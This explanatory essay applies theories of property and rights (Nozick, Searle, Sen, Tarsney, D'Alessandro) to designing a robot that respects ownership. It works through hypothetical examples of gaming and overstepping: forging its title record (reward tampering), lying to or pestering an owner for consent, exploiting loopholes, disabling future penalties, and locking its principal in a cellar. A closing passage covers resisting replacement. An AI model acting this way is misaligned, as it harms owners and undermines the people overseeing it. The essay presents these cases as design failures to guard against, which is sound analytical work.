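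The American philosopher Robert Nozick built his entitlement theory of justice on this dependence in *Distributive Justice* (1974), a part of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A principle of acquisition covers how people come to own unowned things, and a principle of transfer covers how they pass them on. In a perfectly just world, people would be entitled only to things they had acquired under the first principle, or received under the second from someone entitled to them. Each entitlement would therefore depend on a chain of holders going back to a first owner. A third principle, rectification, covers what people should do after someone has broken the other two, such as returning what was taken.

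Nozick compared the chain to a proof, because valid transfers of just holdings produce only just holdings, as valid logical steps from true premises produce only true conclusions. The comparison fails in one respect, because a statement is true if it *could* be derived from true premises, but a holding isn't just merely because it *could* have come about justly. A thief isn't entitled to what he stole even if his victims might have given it to him. So the robot isn't excused by the fact that Ben would probably have said yes.

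An invalid transfer anywhere in the chain affects the transfers that follow. In an example from Essential Scholars (2023), Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones, who therefore has no title to it. A robot that checks only the last step will record Jones as the owner. But it can't trace every chain to its beginning, and people disagree about how to treat titles with an unjust past.

Nozick criticised "end-state" principles, which judge a distribution only by who has how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* shows what these principles leave out by comparing three ways of dividing income among A, B and C. They get 12, 10 and 9 in the first, 4, 22 and 13 in the second, and 20, 8 and 8 in the third. A utilitarian picks the second, which has the highest total, and an egalitarian picks the first, which is the most equal. Hardly anyone would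 still choose by the numbers alone after learning that in the second A is B's slave and C is the overseer, that in the first B and C still exploit A like a slave for one week a month, and that A is free only in the third.

Nozick's best-known argument begins with whatever distribution the reader likes best. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his home games. A million people come during the season, so he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. This breaks the reader's favourite pattern, but everybody was entitled to their money at the start, the fans chose to spend it this way, and those who stayed at home still have their shares. Nozick asked how the result could be unjust. He argued that keeping the pattern would take constant interference, because someone would have to stop people from giving things away or keep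 taking back what they had given. A robot scored on keeping the number of tools in each shed equal would have the same problem. If Ben gave Ana his ladder, the robot would raise its score by carrying the ladder back.

John Rawls, whose theory Nozick was attacking, replied that his principles applied to society's basic institutions, not to what each person holds on a given day. People earn money under rules they know in advance, and those rules include the tax on Chamberlain's windfall. The encyclopedia questions whether this fully answers Nozick, since the rules would have to change unpredictably as the economy changed, and Rawls accepted that adjustments are always necessary.

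Rawls and Nozick both thought that what a particular person owns depends on what people did and which rules they did it under, so a machine that has to respect property must keep track of acts on either view. Rawls would count a lawful tax demand among the acts that move money from one person to another, while Nozick mostly would not. Nozick never listed these acts himself. He called each of his principles a "complicated truth" and left its details open, some of them for local convention to settle.

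### What makes an act count

The philosopher John Searle tried to explain how an act can confer a title. A pocket knife works because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note works only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls facts that depend on such acceptance institutional facts. For years his formula for them was "X counts as Y in context C", the same idea that Jones and Sergot put into logic. For example, making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and some promises count as entering into a contract.

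Searle gives the example of some property he owns in Berkeley. He became its owner because people represented him as the owner, through a deed of sale or something similar, and he remains the owner because they continue to recognise him as such. He argues that recognising such a fact gives people a reason for action that doesn't depend on what they want. The first calculation about the ladder had no way to include such a reason.

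*Status functions and institutional facts* distinguishes the institution of private property from the fact that a particular car belongs to someone. This helps with the worry that, under the theory, Ben might lose his ladder whenever the neighbours got confused about who owned it. They can be wrong about this ladder and still accept the general practice under which he bought it.

The philosopher Barry Smith thought that Searle's formula confused titles with the records of them. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith and Searle (2003) disagree about a Dutch painting that changed hands in Amsterdam a century ago and turned up 90 years later in a family's cellar in Genoa. After a ten-year investigation, the family has just received papers that confirm its ownership. Smith argued that if the family owns the painting now, it also owned it during the decades when there were no papers. He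 then imagined someone who kills the owner of a house, hides the body and alters the register, so that everybody wrongly counts the killer as the owner. Something similar happened in East Germany between 1945 and 1949, when officials painted over the old titles in the land registers or removed the pages, and wrote in new titles.

Searle replied that these cases fit his theory. He said that calling someone the *real* owner means that people have preferred criteria for ownership, and that these should prevail over what people happen to do in a particular case. He denied that whose painting it is could be a fact totally independent of human observers. But he conceded that he had been wrong to call the magnetic traces on a bank's disks money, since they only represent money. A robot's designer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both men distinguish a title from the entry that records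 it.

### Adding a title record

The obvious repair is to add a title record to the robot's model of the world, listing who owns each thing and who has a licence to use it. The state then has two parts, the physical facts *s* and the record *τ* (the Greek letter tau). Each act *a* may change both, but the record follows its own rule:

`new τ = update(τ, a)` if *a* is a valid act, and `new τ = τ` otherwise.

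A gift changes the recorded owner, a loan adds a licence, and a theft leaves the record unchanged. The designer can now subtract 100 units whenever the robot uses something without its owner's licence. Using the ladder still scores 25 after a gift or a loan, but it scores 25 − 100 = −75 without the owner's agreement. Nozick would not have wanted a penalty, since he thought that rights limit what people may do however much they would gain. Chess programs similarly store whether a player may still castle, because the position of the pieces doesn't show whether the king has already moved.

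This is an improvement, but the record has to be stored somewhere, in a file or in the robot's memory, and the robot may be able to edit it. If the effort of replacing "Ben" with "Ana" lowers the score by 1, using the ladder afterwards scores 25 − 1 = 24 instead of −75. AI safety researchers call this kind of manipulation reward tampering. The earlier argument also applies here. In one history Ben gives Ana the ladder and the robot records the gift, while in another the robot forges the same entry. The ladder and the file end up the same in both, so no function of their final states can score the histories differently.

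A better design treats the file only as evidence of what happened. To evaluate a plan, the robot applies the update rule to the acts in that plan, regardless of what the file would contain afterwards. Forging an entry is not a valid act, so Ben still owns the ladder and the plan "forge the entry, then use the ladder" scores 25 − 100 − 1 = −76. The robot gains nothing from forgery as long as it evaluates plans using the rule and knowledge it has now, rather than what it would believe after carrying them out.

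It still depends on evidence that others can falsify. The officials who painted over the land registers would have misled a robot as easily as a person. Scoring the robot by whom the neighbours *regard* as the owner would be worse, because it could then score well by misleading them, as the killer in Barry Smith's example did. The robot can also benefit from gaps in the evidence. If it treats a thing with no recorded owner as free to use, it does better by not reading the name that Ben has painted on the ladder.

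### What valid consent would need

A robot that cannot gain by forging Ben's permission can still try to get him to give it. His yes is worth 25 units to the robot, which would otherwise have to leave the ladder alone and score 0. Suppose that he is at home after all, that each phone call annoys him by one unit, and that he gives in at the tenth. The robot would score 25 − 10 = 15, so it makes ten calls. It would score higher by lying. If it told him that the roof was about to fall on Ana, he would probably agree at once.

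The encyclopedia's article suggests that a transfer of title takes "some sort of informed and voluntary interaction" between the two people, which is about as far as Nozick's theory goes. To apply those words to Ben's yes, a machine would need at least the following conditions:

- Ben has the power to license the ladder and is in a fit state to decide.
- He meant what he said or did as permission. Silence is not enough.
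- He knew who would use the ladder, for what and for how long, and the licence covers only that.
- Neither the robot nor anyone working with it gave him a false belief without which he would have refused.
- Refusing would not have cost him anything he had a claim to.

The condition about false beliefs depends on what Ben *would* have done, which nobody can observe. It also doesn't cover everything that people call deception. If Ben lends the ladder because he expects a dry weekend, and the robot has seen a storm warning but doesn't mention it, the robot hasn't given him a false belief. Whether it should have mentioned the warning depends on what neighbours owe each other.

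Pressure is even harder to judge. "Lend us the ladder or I'll let down your tyres" is a threat, but "lend us the ladder or Ana won't lend you her drill again" is only hard bargaining, because Ben has a claim to his tyres and none to Ana's drill. So the definition of a valid transfer depends on consent, and the definition of consent depends on what people already own. The robot can avoid a vicious circle by looking up the tyres in the record as it stood before the conversation, but any mistake in that record then carries over into its judgments about consent. The ten phone calls also meet every condition on the list, unless Ben has a claim not to be pestered.

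### Gaps in the list of valid acts

An agent that maximises a score will also look for the easiest way to change the record. Suppose the list includes abandonment, which the designer has defined as leaving a thing beside the bins on collection day. Ben puts the ladder down on the pavement for a minute. The robot wheels Ana's bins up to it, and the ladder now counts as abandoned, although the robot never touched it. The designer can add that the owner must have put the thing beside the bins himself, but the robot can still tell Ben that the ladder is rotten and wait for him to throw it out.

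The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar problem for Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill from one person's kitchen into another's, where the second person mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick had to accept that the pin had changed owners. The encyclopedia answers that a step must be of a kind that transfers title, as well as being free of injustice. A designer should therefore list the acts that change the ownership record and let nothing else change it. If the designer instead listed the forbidden acts and let everything else change the record, every accident the designer had not thought of would become a way to acquire things.

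Even a careful list goes out of date. Searle points out that people sometimes create a status without any established procedure, as when a group makes Sally its boss by deciding nothing until she arrives. In the same way, neighbours could come to treat an old ladder as everyone's after its owner moves away. Years later, a robot with a fixed list would still wait for the owner's permission, which is a fairly harmless mistake. Letting the robot add new acts to the list whenever it thinks customs have changed would avoid this mistake, but the robot could exploit that freedom.

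### Light, noise and radio waves

The title record also doesn't specify what counts as interfering with a thing. Ben owns his house and garden. While the robot mends Ana's roof, its lamp shines on his wall, its hammering comes through his windows, and its radio signals pass through his kitchen. If anything that crosses his boundary without permission is a violation, the robot has to stop work.

Physics does not determine how strong a beam of light must be to count as trespass, a point the economist David Friedman made by comparing a laser with a flashlight. Econlib (2014) gives the philosopher Michael Huemer's version. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house plainly violates his property rights, but turning on a lamp at home does not, even though some of its photons will reach him. Both send light across the same boundary, though the laser has a hundred million times the power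 of a ten-watt lamp. Huemer concludes that the broad outlines of property may be natural but that law or convention has to settle the details.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard proposed something like a threshold. *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard’s Critics Actually Read* (2015), a blog post in his defence, quotes his view that an invasion of property must, roughly, not only cross a boundary but also interfere with the owner's use of the property, which radio waves don't do. Gene Callahan, the critic the post answers, asked what had happened to Rothbard's belief that value is subjective. If only Ben can say what counts as a loss to him, he can say that the lamp bothers him, and nobody else can measure his loss against a threshold.

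The ladder shows a different weakness. Suppose a day's hammering would harm Ben by 8 units in lost peace and quiet. Any limit on harm high enough to let the robot hammer would also let it take the ladder, which harms him by only 5. Yet most people would accept the hammering and object to the taking. An essay from FEE, a free-market foundation, defends Rothbard partly by pointing to his distinction between trespass and nuisance, which is more useful here. Broadly, the law treats entering land or taking things as wrong even if it does no damage, but noise and smells as wrong only if they are unreasonable. A robot could likewise treat any use of Ben's things without permission as wrong, and apply a harm threshold only to disturbances such as noise and smells that reach his property.

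FEE's essay also covers the case in which people did have an absolute right against other people's photons. They could presumably waive it, but one refusal would keep the lamp off. If the light reaches 50 neighbours and each is independently 95 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all agree is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

Custom works better than a bare threshold or an absolute right because it can depend on more than quantity. Ana's neighbours may tolerate hammering on Saturday morning but complain about the same noise at midnight. But a machine has to find out what the local custom is, and there may not be one yet for the things that machines do. For example, the robot may navigate with harmless laser pulses that also measure the inside of Ben's shed, and the neighbours may never have considered whether that is all right.

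Where custom does not settle who owns something, people can create a new kind of property. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, suggested this in a mailing-list post of 2 January 1999. Another member had apparently complained that radio regulation stops people from arranging wire and batteries as they like on their own land, and that the same logic would let a regulator control light bulbs. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that the radio waves were going all over *his* land, and that the sender might as well dump sewage on his lawn. He then imagined a group of "Libertarian AIs" that had known only information and were meeting the physical world for the first time. They would find that a right to walk anywhere conflicts with a right to work undisturbed, and would solve the problem by inventing the ownership of places. He thought radio was just another kind of limited space.

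Governments have done much of what he described by licensing frequencies to particular users in particular areas. Two stations with separate channels no longer have to argue about whose waves cross whose garden. But someone has to decide who gets which channel at the start, and that decision can't be derived from the conflicting rights that made the new property necessary. The robot can't make such a decision alone either. It could divide the evening air above the two gardens into hours for hammering and hours for quiet, and record Ana as the owner of the hammering hours. On Searle's account, that record would give Ben no reason to put up with the noise until he and the other neighbours had accepted the scheme.

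## Should respect for property be a goal to maximise or a limit on action?

Suppose the neighbours have agreed on what counts as interference, and the robot keeps a reliable title record, which shows that the ladder is Ben's and that he hasn't lent it. The robot's designer still has to decide how this information should affect what the robot does.

One option is to keep the penalty for unlicensed use. A penalty of 100 units was enough to protect the ladder, but one of 20 would not be, because taking it would still score 25 − 20 = 5. With a penalty of 50 the total is −25, and the robot leaves it alone. But if heavy rain is on the way and a finished roof is worth 200 units to Ana, the total is 200 − 5 − 50 = 145, and the robot takes the ladder again. A penalty works like a price, and an agent with enough to gain will pay it. (Ben doesn't receive the 50 units. Whether compensating him would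 make a difference is a separate question.)

### One theft to prevent two

The designer must also decide whose violations count. Thefts seem bad whoever commits them, so the designer might subtract 50 units for every theft in the street. Suppose that thieves are about to empty two other neighbours' sheds, and that the robot could stop them by sounding the alarm on Ana's chimney, which it can reach only with Ben's ladder. The robot loses 2 × 50 = 100 units for the two thefts if it leaves the ladder alone, but only 50 for its own theft if it takes the ladder, so it takes it.

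In the case of the ladder and the alarm, this may seem reasonable, and Ben might well be pleased. In Nozick's harsher example, an enraged mob is about to kill and burn its way through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a person he knows to be innocent. If the aim is to minimise violations of rights, he should do it. Nozick called this aim a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He proposed that rights are side constraints, limits on what an agent may itself do, which hold even when breaking one would lead to fewer violations overall. His reason was that people lead separate lives. The innocent person gets nothing in return for being punished, and there is no larger being for whom the others' gains make up for that person's loss. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when the alternative is a moral catastrophe.

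Many philosophers find side constraints puzzling. If a theft is bad enough to forbid, two thefts are presumably worse, so it seems odd to forbid a theft that would prevent two others. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised this problem in 1982. It is now called the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes the most popular answer, which is that such rules are agent-relative. They give each person a reason not to steal, rather than a reason to reduce the total amount of stealing.

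### Utilities for one agent at one time

If the rules are agent-relative, perhaps the utility function can be too. The designer could subtract 50 units only for the robot's own violations. The robot would then lose 50 units by taking the ladder to reach the alarm and none by leaving it, so it would leave the ladder, as a side constraint requires.

The trouble returns when the robot can prevent its own later violations. Suppose a faulty update will install itself tonight and make the robot carry off two bicycles tomorrow. The robot can block the update only by climbing to Ana's aerial on Ben's ladder. The penalty is 50 for one violation now and 100 for two tomorrow, so the robot takes the ladder. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks this reasoning misses something characteristic of deontology. On his view, a person ought not to tell a lie now even if he would otherwise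 certainly tell five equally wrong lies later. D'Alessandro cites several philosophers who disagree, holding that people should violate a few rights now if they would otherwise violate more later.

A designer who sides with Tarsney can make the function depend on the time as well:

`u(robot, t, h) = benefits in h − 50 × (violations by the robot at time t in h)`

Here *h* is a whole history and *t* is the moment of choice. Tonight's function doesn't count tomorrow's bicycles, so the robot leaves the ladder where it is. This is the right result, but the robot now has different aims at every moment, and they conflict. On Sunday, it counts the 25 units it would gain by taking the ladder on Monday but not the penalty, because the violation would happen on Monday. It therefore has a reason to switch off Monday's penalty in advance. It also has a reason to send a second robot for the ladder, since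 the function counts only its own violations. The designer can class both moves as violations, much as the law punishes people who arrange for others to commit crimes, but only after anticipating them.

Philosophers call this kind of translation consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says that a utility function can reproduce a theory's verdicts without explaining them, since a person who refuses to steal need not be thinking about a quantity of badness. For a machine, the verdicts may be all that matters, in which case the choice between a goal and a limit is partly one of notation. But the notation affects which mistakes are easy to make. For example, if a designer forgets to include the time or the agent in a utility function, the robot will steal to reduce theft.

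### Two fences and a pot of pink paint

So far the robot has been weighing violations against benefits. Ranking outcomes raises a deeper difficulty, because it is sometimes impossible to respect both people's rights and their wishes. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He started from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If someone wants pink walls in his own house, it shouldn't matter that most of the community would prefer white.

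Let Ana and Ben each own a fence, which the robot can paint pink or leave alone. Ben dislikes pink, and he sees Ana's fence more than his own. Ana loves pink, and she sees Ben's fence more than her own. They rank the four possible results like this:

| | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neither fence pink | Both pink |
| Second | Only Ben's pink | Only Ben's pink |
| Third | Only Ana's pink | Only Ana's pink |
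| Worst | Both pink | Neither fence pink |

The robot looks for the best result overall, using two modest principles. The first is that when two results differ only in the colour of an owner's fence, that owner's preference should decide which is better. The second, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that one result is better than another if everybody prefers it.

"Neither pink" and "only Ben's pink" differ only in Ben's fence, so Ben decides, and "neither" is better. "Neither pink" and "only Ana's pink" differ only in Ana's fence, so Ana decides, and "only Ana's" is better. Both of them prefer "only Ben's" to "only Ana's", so "only Ben's" is better than that. The ranking therefore runs in a circle:

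`only Ben's > only Ana's > neither > only Ben's`

A robot that kept moving to a better result would paint and strip the fences forever. No utility function can fix this, because it would have to give each of the three results in the cycle a higher number than the next, which is impossible. Whatever numbers the designer picks, the robot will either override an owner's preference about their own fence or prefer a result that both owners like less.

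Sen's theorem generalises this to any rule that takes in people's preferences, whatever they are, and picks at least one best option from every set. No such rule can both satisfy the Pareto principle and let at least two people each decide between even one pair of options. Sen illustrated this with a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In Econlib's retelling, Mr Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Mr Lewd. Mr Lewd would most enjoy making Mr Prude read it.

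The circle depends on Ana and Ben caring about each other's fences. One response is to ignore such preferences, but neighbours often have them, and for good reasons. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed another in 1974. Roughly, he let people waive a right when insisting on it would lead to something they like less. The Mapping Ignorance website reports a more recent attempt that allowed for people seeing and describing the same events differently. Some hoped this would soften the paradox, but the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can return.

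### Rights as permitted choices

Nozick rejected Sen's use of rights to rank outcomes. In his view, each person exercises his or her rights, which fixes some features of the world, and any ranking of outcomes applies only to what is left. Ben chooses the colour of his fence and Ana chooses hers. Nobody has to rank the four possible results, so no circular ranking arises.

Peter Gärdenfors made this idea precise in 1981, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed it further with game forms in *Individual Rights Revisited*. A game form lists the choices open to each person and the outcome of every combination of choices, but not people's preferences. Ben's right over his fence means that he may choose either "paint" or "don't paint", whatever anyone else does.

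They also argued that Sen's version often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right. Suppose Ben wants his fence to match Ana's, and both must order their paint on the same day without talking. He orders white and she orders green. He would have preferred both fences green, and that result differs from the actual one only in the colour of his own fence, so on Sen's test the outcome violates his right. But nobody stopped him from choosing his colour; he just guessed wrong about Ana's.

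The conflict with the Pareto principle remains, however. Ana prefers to paint her fence and Ben prefers to leave his unpainted, whatever the other does. If both exercise their rights, only Ana's fence ends up pink, although both would have preferred only Ben's to be pink. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) gives conditions under which game forms lead to such results. Sen also replied that a game form doesn't determine which choices a society should permit. To decide whether Ana may paint her fence any colour, play music at midnight or burn tyres, people have to consider how these choices affect others.

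Both points seem right. Together they suggest that the neighbours or their lawmakers should consider outcomes when they decide who may do what, and that Ana's robot should then take those permissions as given. The robot may point out that Ana and Ben would both be happier if he painted his fence and she left hers alone, and they may sign a contract to do so. But if the robot painted Ben's fence pink on its own initiative because the result was better for everyone, it would violate his right.

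### Putting a limit into a decision procedure

The most direct way to build this into a machine is to remove the forbidden actions before it compares the rest:

`choose the action a in permitted(s) with the highest expected utility`

Here *permitted(s)* contains the actions open to the robot in state *s* that don't use anyone's things without a licence. The robot never calculates what it would gain from taking the ladder, so the size of that gain no longer matters. It still uses benefits to choose among the permitted actions, such as asking Ben, renting a ladder or working more slowly from the scaffold.

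A simple filter sometimes leaves no permitted actions, though, and the robot always needs at least one. Suppose the robot is halfway up to the roof when it learns that the ladder is Ben's. Staying on the ladder uses it, and so does climbing down, so the filter forbids both, even though climbing down at once is plainly better than finishing the job first.

Strict priority handles this case. The robot gives each action a pair of numbers, −*v* for the violations it involves and *b* for its benefits, and compares the benefits only if the violations are equal:

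`(−v₁, b₁) beats (−v₂, b₂) if v₁ < v₂, or if v₁ = v₂ and b₁ > b₂`

If climbing down counts as one violation and finishing the job as five, the robot climbs down. When it can avoid all violations, it behaves as it would with the filter. Philosophers call this ordering lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

Engineers who want a machine to plan over many steps often use a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. It receives a reward *r(s, a)* and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. Here the state includes the title record. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost *c(s, a)*, which here is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a budget *d*. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves:

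`maximise    E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]`

`subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d`

The sums run over the time steps *t*, E is the expected value under the policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

Suppose the robot will have one chance to take the ladder and its budget is 0.1. The best policy is to take the ladder with probability 0.1, for an expected gain of 2.5 units. We would not call a neighbour respectful for deciding at random whether to steal, even if the chance of theft was only one in ten. With a budget of zero, the robot never takes the ladder.

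In problems like this one, the best policy under a budget also maximises *r* − λ*c* for a suitable penalty λ. For the ladder, λ is 25, the penalty at which the robot is indifferent between taking and leaving. A designer can set the penalty, which then determines the expected number of violations, or set a budget for that number, which then determines the penalty. If rain makes the roof worth 200 units, a penalty of 50 no longer protects the ladder, but a robot with a budget of 0.1 still takes it at most one time in ten.

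Any budget above zero allows trade-offs over time, so the robot may commit one violation now to leave room for its plans later. Discounting makes this worse. If γ is 0.9, a theft ten steps from now uses up about a third as much of the budget as a theft today, so the robot can fit more thefts into the budget by postponing them. The designer can remove this incentive by not discounting violations, at least for a job with a fixed end. A budget of zero is closest to what Nozick had in mind, but it only works if the robot can be certain that an action violates nobody's rights.

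### When the robot is not sure

A machine can almost never be certain who owns an object. The hammer in Ana's toolbox may be one she borrowed from Ben years ago and forgot to return. Estimating the probability that an object belongs to someone is a learning problem, but the machine also needs a rule for acting on its estimates.

If violations carry an infinite penalty, even a one-in-a-billion chance that picking up the hammer violates someone's property rights is an infinite expected loss, so the robot may not pick it up. The robot also couldn't prefer that risk to certain theft, because both have an expected value of minus infinity. Strict priority avoids this tie, but if the robot compares expected violations first, it will give up any benefit to make a tiny risk slightly smaller, and Ana's roof will never be finished.

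Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions has three bad options. They can forbid every act that has any chance of breaking the rule, which forbids nearly everything. They can forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but then the rule never applies, since even Ben's name on the ladder doesn't make his ownership certain. Or they can set a threshold between the two. Huemer illustrates the problem with criminal trials. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, a court must either demand certainty and convict nobody, or accept less and sooner or later punish someone innocent.

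Suppose the designer lets the robot use a thing whenever the chance that this violates someone's rights is below 5 per cent. During a month of work, the robot uses 100 different tools, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of belonging to someone who hasn't agreed. The rule permits every use, but the robot has about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of committing at least one violation, and on average it will commit four.

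Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, sharpened this objection with an example about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. His moral theory permits him to kill a skier who means to cause the avalanche but absolutely forbids him to kill one who doesn't know what he is doing. If each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent and the threshold is again 5 per cent, he may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so it seems that he may not shoot both. If he applies the theory to each shot separately, he may shoot both with two bullets but not with one. Ana's robot would likewise be free to fetch two doubtful tools in two trips but not in one,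 even though the number of trips has no bearing on anyone's property rights.

### Replies to the two skiers

David Enoch and two colleagues answered in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. The marksman runs only a 4 per cent risk of wronging each skier, so he may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This suits property fairly well, because Ben's claim is his own and doesn't get stronger when the robot also takes a risk with someone else's drill. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same puzzle returns when several risks fall on one person, as when both doubtful tools might be Ben's. The rule can also favour spreading risks. It would let the robot expose 100 owners to a 4 per cent risk each, so that about four lose something, but forbid it to expose one owner to a 6 per cent risk.

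Tarsney defends thresholds in another way. Critics complain that any particular number is arbitrary, so he derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. In the ladder case, suppose that keeping a duty ranks above any ordinary benefit and breaking one ranks below any ordinary loss:

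| | If the ladder is Ben's | If anyone may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Duty kept (best) | 0 |
| Take it | Duty broken (worst) | 25 |

Let *q* be the chance that the ladder is Ben's. Only leaving it can produce the best result, and leaving it is always worth at least 0, whereas taking it may be worth less. The comparison therefore depends on the chance of getting 25 or better, which is *q* for leaving and 1 − *q* for taking. Leaving dominates when *q* is at least 1 − *q*, which means at least 50 per cent. This threshold follows from the comparison, so nobody has to choose it. In one of Tarsney's examples, where the benefit is also uncertain, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

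This is a low standard for taking someone else's ladder, and far too low for a judge deciding whether to punish a defendant. Tarsney admits this and treats his threshold as a minimum, to which people can add stricter principles. For the skiers, he holds that the marksman makes two choices even if he carries them out with one bullet, and that a moral theory should judge each choice on its own. By the same reasoning, the robot would make a separate choice about each item in its armful. But if the marksman *can't* shoot the skiers separately, he faces only one choice. Whether he may shoot both therefore depends on whether he could have shot them separately, even if he wouldn't have done so. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of his view.

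He also presents a further-reaching argument against absolute rules, which he finds fairly compelling. Suppose a person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people may each do so, or one person may do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button, even though someone innocent will almost certainly die. A few more small steps lead to permitting the killing of ten known innocents to save ten thousand people, which an absolute rule forbids. The argument has less force against a rule that Ana's robot must not take ladders, because most people already accept exceptions to that rule when lives are at stake.

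The remaining reply goes back to finite penalties but caps benefits, so the penalty rules out certain violations but can be weighed against benefits when a violation is only a risk. In the encyclopedia's example, which follows a proposal by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units in total, while killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000. No number of lives justifies a certain killing, but saving enough people can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of one. With the same numbers for property, the robot may take the ladder for 25 units only if the chance of a violation is below 2.5 per cent. If rain raises the benefit to the cap of 100, the robot may accept a risk of up to 10 per cent.

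This gives the same result whether the robot carries the tools together or separately, since each 4 per cent risk subtracts 40 units either way. It also gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose the ladder has a 4 per cent chance of being Ben's, and asking subtracts 1 unit. Taking it without asking is worth 25 − 40 = −15, and leaving it is worth 0. If the robot asks first and takes the ladder only if it is free to use, it can expect 0.96 × 25 − 1 = 23. A robot with a 5 per cent threshold would have taken the ladder without asking.

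Under the cap, further good counts for almost nothing once benefits are close to 100 units, and the robot becomes extremely cautious about losing what it already has. The designer also has to know in advance how large benefits can get. Even so, Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that almost all theories with absolute prohibitions can deal with risk in some way like this, because they don't require a particular formula. The critics showed that certain formulas fail, but they mistook those formulas for the theories themselves.

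Other writers would ignore very small risks, a strategy that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. This lets the robot pick up the hammer, but if it does so a million times, the combined risk it ignores becomes large. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ben may well accept that Ana's robot will sometimes pick up his hammer by mistake if his own robot makes similar mistakes and both return what they took. Lee-Stronach complains that Hansson doesn't explain what makes a risk part of such a system. This is perhaps easier to settle among neighbours, who can agree on an error rate and on what happens after an error. *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar's outline of a decision theory for deontology, includes the idea that even a permissible act can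 wrong someone and call for an apology or reparation. A robot that uses the rule only to filter its actions can't account for this, because it stops applying the rule once it has acted.

### Could a rule-following machine still be dangerous?

A machine could handle all these risks well and still do great harm while following its rules. The philosopher D'Alessandro argues that a morally aligned AI, meaning one guided by plausible moral rules, need not be safe. He concentrates on deontology because it looks like the most promising kind of morality for safety. Many versions of it forbid harming people, and logicians have already formalised parts of it.

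D'Alessandro's main example starts from a common principle that harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit someone to the same degree. Having a child creates a life with both pain and pleasure. If causing pain counts as harming, then having a child is permissible only if the pleasures are far greater than the pains, and in an ordinary life perhaps they aren't. In that case, people should stop having children. Most people who hear this argument conclude that something is wrong with the principle. D'Alessandro worries that a machine may lack the common sense, self-doubt and social pressure that keep people from acting on such conclusions.

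A machine with side constraints would not kill people to stop them from having children. It might only refuse to help with fertility treatment. But suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds, and it aims to minimise the total of its *own* future violations. Disabling about 10¹⁰ people now would prevent it from helping to create 10²³ or more people later, so it would disable them. If it may not commit any violation along the way, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and might succeed if it were very persuasive.

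The same reasoning applies on a small scale. Suppose Ana often sends the robot to fetch things without asking their owners. If the robot aims to minimise its own future thefts, locking Ana in the cellar is a good way to do so, provided that this counts as less bad than the thefts. The danger comes from treating violations of the limit as a quantity to reduce over time. A robot that only removes forbidden actions from its present choices has no such reason to lock her up. It refuses each time she asks it to fetch Ben's drill, and otherwise carries on with the roof.

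This answers one part of D'Alessandro's argument, at least for a machine whose rules are as narrow as the robot's. He is concerned with machines that use a moral theory to judge almost everything they do, and a rule against taking ladders doesn't imply anything about having children. But narrow rules give less protection against a machine resisting its replacement. D'Alessandro notes that a machine that often refuses requests is likely to be replaced, and that it may regard its successor's acts as its own. Whether it then tries to prevent the replacement depends on its other goals, and a rule about property restrains it only if it would have to use someone's things.

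An obvious remedy is to add safety rules that override everything else, such as "never kill people". D'Alessandro replies that these rules have the same problems with risk as any other absolute prohibition, and that they may contradict the theory they are meant to correct. The work on capped benefits weakens the first objection, since a designer can make the prohibition very strong without making it infinite, but it doesn't help with contradictions. Another remedy is to make harms count only, say, twice as much as benefits, so that having children becomes permissible again. But the closer the two weights are, the more the machine behaves like the utility maximiser that would have taken Ben's ladder. When readers of an earlier draft suggested that a powerful AI might look for loopholes in its rules, D'Alessandro agreed and added that its behaviour would depend on more than their wording.

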